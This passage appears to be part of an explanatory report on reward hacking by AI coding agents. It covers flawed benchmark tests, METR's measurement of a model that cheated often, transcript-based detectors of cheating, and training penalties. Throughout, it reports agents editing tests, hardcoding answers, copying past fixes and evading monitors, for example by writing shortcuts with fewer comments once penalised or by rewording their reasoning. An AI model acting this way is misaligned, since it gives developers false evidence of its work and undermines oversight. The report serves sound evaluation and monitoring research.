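- In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
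- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality. One description covers a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, while the detailed account also includes faults in the descriptions.

The figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed. There were about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. Looking at failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it will mostly miss tests that are too lenient.

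OpenAI also found that models could recall some of the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A recalled fix may work, so it could deserve a reward in training, but it is poor evidence of programming skill.

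OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgments put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

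Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3%. If 30% were broken, passing every other task would give only 70%, so models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of writing their own.

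### Three estimates for one model

Capable agents can find such shortcuts often enough to make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an estimate of how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

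METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The evaluation result depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
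|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, when it may only have taken an easier route. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the runs avoids both errors but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. All three figures also depend on detecting the cheating, since an undetected cheating run would count as a success in every row.

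METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model's software skills were probably not far beyond those of its competitors. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Reading the agent's transcript

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small neural network to detect cheating in transcripts of an agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results. On new tasks, the network had an AUROC of 0.947. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean transcripts, it caught 83% of the hacks.

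The transcripts came from Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*. They told three leading models to look for ways to pass the tests in 1,860 tasks without doing the intended work, and confirmed that this was possible in 331 of the tasks. In 2,243 of the 3,632 recorded hacks, the submitted program contained no meaningful logic.

A detector could easily learn to recognise the instruction to cheat instead of the cheating. Belenky and colleagues therefore used versions of the transcripts in which a language model had reworded explicit mentions of hacking, and dropped the one-third that still referred to the instruction. Bercovich and colleagues had already asked GPT-5.4 to judge the transcripts, giving it different amounts of information.

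| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judge | Original reasoning, actions and results | 0.968 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 judge | Reworded reasoning, actions and results | 0.947 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 judge | Actions and results | 0.917 | 44% |
| Small network | Reworded reasoning, actions and results | 0.947 | 83% |
| Small network | Actions and results | 0.621 | 9% |
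| Small network, retrained without reasoning | Actions and results | 0.763 | 23% |

The judge and the network scored different sets of transcripts. When Belenky and colleagues compared the two on the same 442 transcripts, the judge caught 71% of the hacks and the network caught 91%. They estimate, but did not measure, that the network costs roughly 10,000 times less per transcript.

Both detectors did worse without the agent's reasoning, so they rely partly on the agent's own account of its plan. The actions also provide some evidence, and the retrained network gave higher scores to agents that inspected the program checking their work. But it missed hacks in which the agent opened and searched files much as an honest programmer would. Relying on reasoning makes a detector easier to fool. After a language model rewrote the reasoning for 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, without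 changing the commands, seven escaped detection.

The judge also gave high scores to many transcripts labelled as clean. Its median suspicion score was 0.94 out of 1 for agents that were told to cheat but earned no reward by cheating, compared with 0.05 for agents that were never told to. Belenky and colleagues say the first group refused, but about half of them earned no reward at all, and Bercovich and colleagues call those cases failed attempts. Some of these agents may have tried to cheat and failed, in which case their high scores were warranted.

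### Attempts that fail

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this labelling problem. They collected 173,561 transcripts of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, working on programming problems with up to three tries at each. The prompts encouraged shortcuts. A transcript counted as an attempted exploit if the final files contained a shortcut, such as changed tests or expected answers written into the program. It counted as a successful exploit only if the program also passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones.

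In the test problems where the agent could edit the visible tests, 2,478 transcripts contained an attempted exploit, but only 333 contained a successful one. A detector trained on successes therefore learns to treat most attempts as clean. Seven such detectors had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65 when distinguishing attempts from clean transcripts. When Jiang and colleagues trained the same detectors on attempts, all seven scored at least 0.94. These figures compare transcripts on the same problem, so a detector can't succeed by recognising problems that are easy to cheat on.

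Their best detector that needed no extra pass through the language model combined the agent's internal activity with features of the final files. It had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 99% of the shortcuts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Unlike mechanistic anomaly detection, it learned from labelled examples of cheating. GPT-5.4 supplied most of those labels, so the score largely measures agreement with another model's judgment. A second model agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of an earlier set.

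The agent cheated in only about 1% of runs when the prompt did not invite shortcuts. If the detector were equally accurate on those runs, about half its alarms would be false.

The experiments also show that monitoring only one ancestor of the reward can miss shortcuts. A detector based on 15 features of the files' syntax scored 0.988 when the agent could edit the tests. When the tests were read-only, it scored 0.500, the same as guessing, probably because the agent now had to put the shortcut in its own program. Monitoring test results would not help detect shortcuts among the read-only transcripts that passed every visible test, since their results are identical. A detector of internal activity still scored 0.993 on those transcripts.

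### Training against a detector

Jiang and colleagues then used their detectors to change the reward:

reward = (1 if the visible tests pass, otherwise 0) − λ × (detector's score)

The score runs from 0 for clean work to 1 for a clear shortcut, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A successful shortcut with a score of 1 receives a reward of 1 − λ, while an honest failure with a score of 0 receives 0. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut receives 0.5, still more than the honest failure. With λ = 10, it receives −9.

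Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing programs cheated. Penalties of 2 or 10 based on internal activity cut that share to 1–5% and raised honest passes from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. With a penalty of 0.5, 81% of passing programs still cheated.

A penalty from a detector that read the words in the final files stopped working during training. The detector's AUROC on the agent's passing programs fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating returned to 46% of passes. The agent now wrote shortcuts with few comments, and the detector missed 339 of 344. A detector of internal activity that was not used in this training still caught 96% of them. Another detector that read the files, using their structure and the literal inputs and outputs they contained, was still accurate after 240 steps.

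These runs lasted at most 360 steps and used one small model, so they don't show that a penalty on internal activity would keep working with longer training or a more capable agent. Removing the cheating also did not improve the tests. Only 16–17% of attempts passed without cheating and also passed the hidden tests, so a large share of the honest passes were still wrong.

### Evidence from outside the transcript

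A transcript may omit facts that determine the reward, such as which files the scoring program read. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) records these facts from the system that runs the evaluation. It traces information from the agent's work to the final reward and uses AI auditors to assess the parts that require interpretation.

The method was tested on 144 runs, using tasks where inspecting the task files alone couldn't establish whether an agent had cheated. It gave no verdict in 18 runs because evidence was missing or conflicting, and was correct in 96% of the rest.

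| Type of run | Judged to have cheated | Judged not to have cheated | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with no shortcut available | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Honest, with a shortcut available | 3 | 37 | 10 |
| Cheating | 50 | 2 | 8 |

In the two missed cases, the method still flagged that a shortcut existed. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the outcome was 36% accurate. The transcript detectors scored much higher on Terminal Wrench, but those scores were AUROC, which isn't comparable with accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where the extra evidence mattered.

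Timing also affects what a monitor can catch. In a larger set of human-reviewed transcripts, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success at 76%. Belenky and colleagues found that their network drew over half its evidence from the first fifth of a transcript, where agents often inspected the tests. An early alarm may therefore detect preparation to cheat, which can look like an honest agent reading the tests to understand the task.

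*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reduces the need for interpretation by planting opportunities to cheat. It adds monitoring and a folder containing the solution and tests to each of 89 tasks. The monitoring gives direct evidence when an agent uses the planted material, but it could miss a different shortcut.

### Hidden tests and judgments of intent

Hidden tests are harder for an agent to exploit than visible ones, but they are still an imperfect measure of whether a program works. *EvilGenie* (2025) found solutions based on rough rules of thumb that passed the hidden tests. A failure could also reflect a gap in the test suite, and some agents cheated without passing all the visible tests. The benchmark found no case where more blatant cheating passed every test on a clearly specified problem, so hidden tests may be a useful filter. In Jiang and colleagues' data, however, 150 shortcuts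 in the read-only setting passed all the hidden tests.

Better tests can't help when it matters how an agent reached a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records belonged together. One agent solved the problem from the data, while another found the answers online and converted them to the required format. Both earned the full reward. Running the tests on a separate machine made no difference, because the submitted file was correct.

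Zheng and colleagues estimate that isolating scoring in a separate environment would remove the exploitable route in 82% to 95% of affected tasks for four of their seven categories of weakness. But none of the isolation measures they examined helped when the scoring rule itself accepted work that didn't fulfil the task.

A model judge can consider evidence that tests ignore, such as the agent's reasoning and the task's instructions. This brings it closer to the intended reward, but it still has to infer what the designer wanted when the instructions leave something out, such as whether the agent may look up answers. Engineers face the same difficulty. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, their judgments overlapped with the agent-assisted review in only 74% of the fault categories that the review assigned.

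If a developer adds hidden tests or a judge's score to the reward, the reward depends directly on those results too, and training will favour anything that improves them. The developer can keep some checks free of this pressure by leaving them out of training, as the unused detector in Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows.
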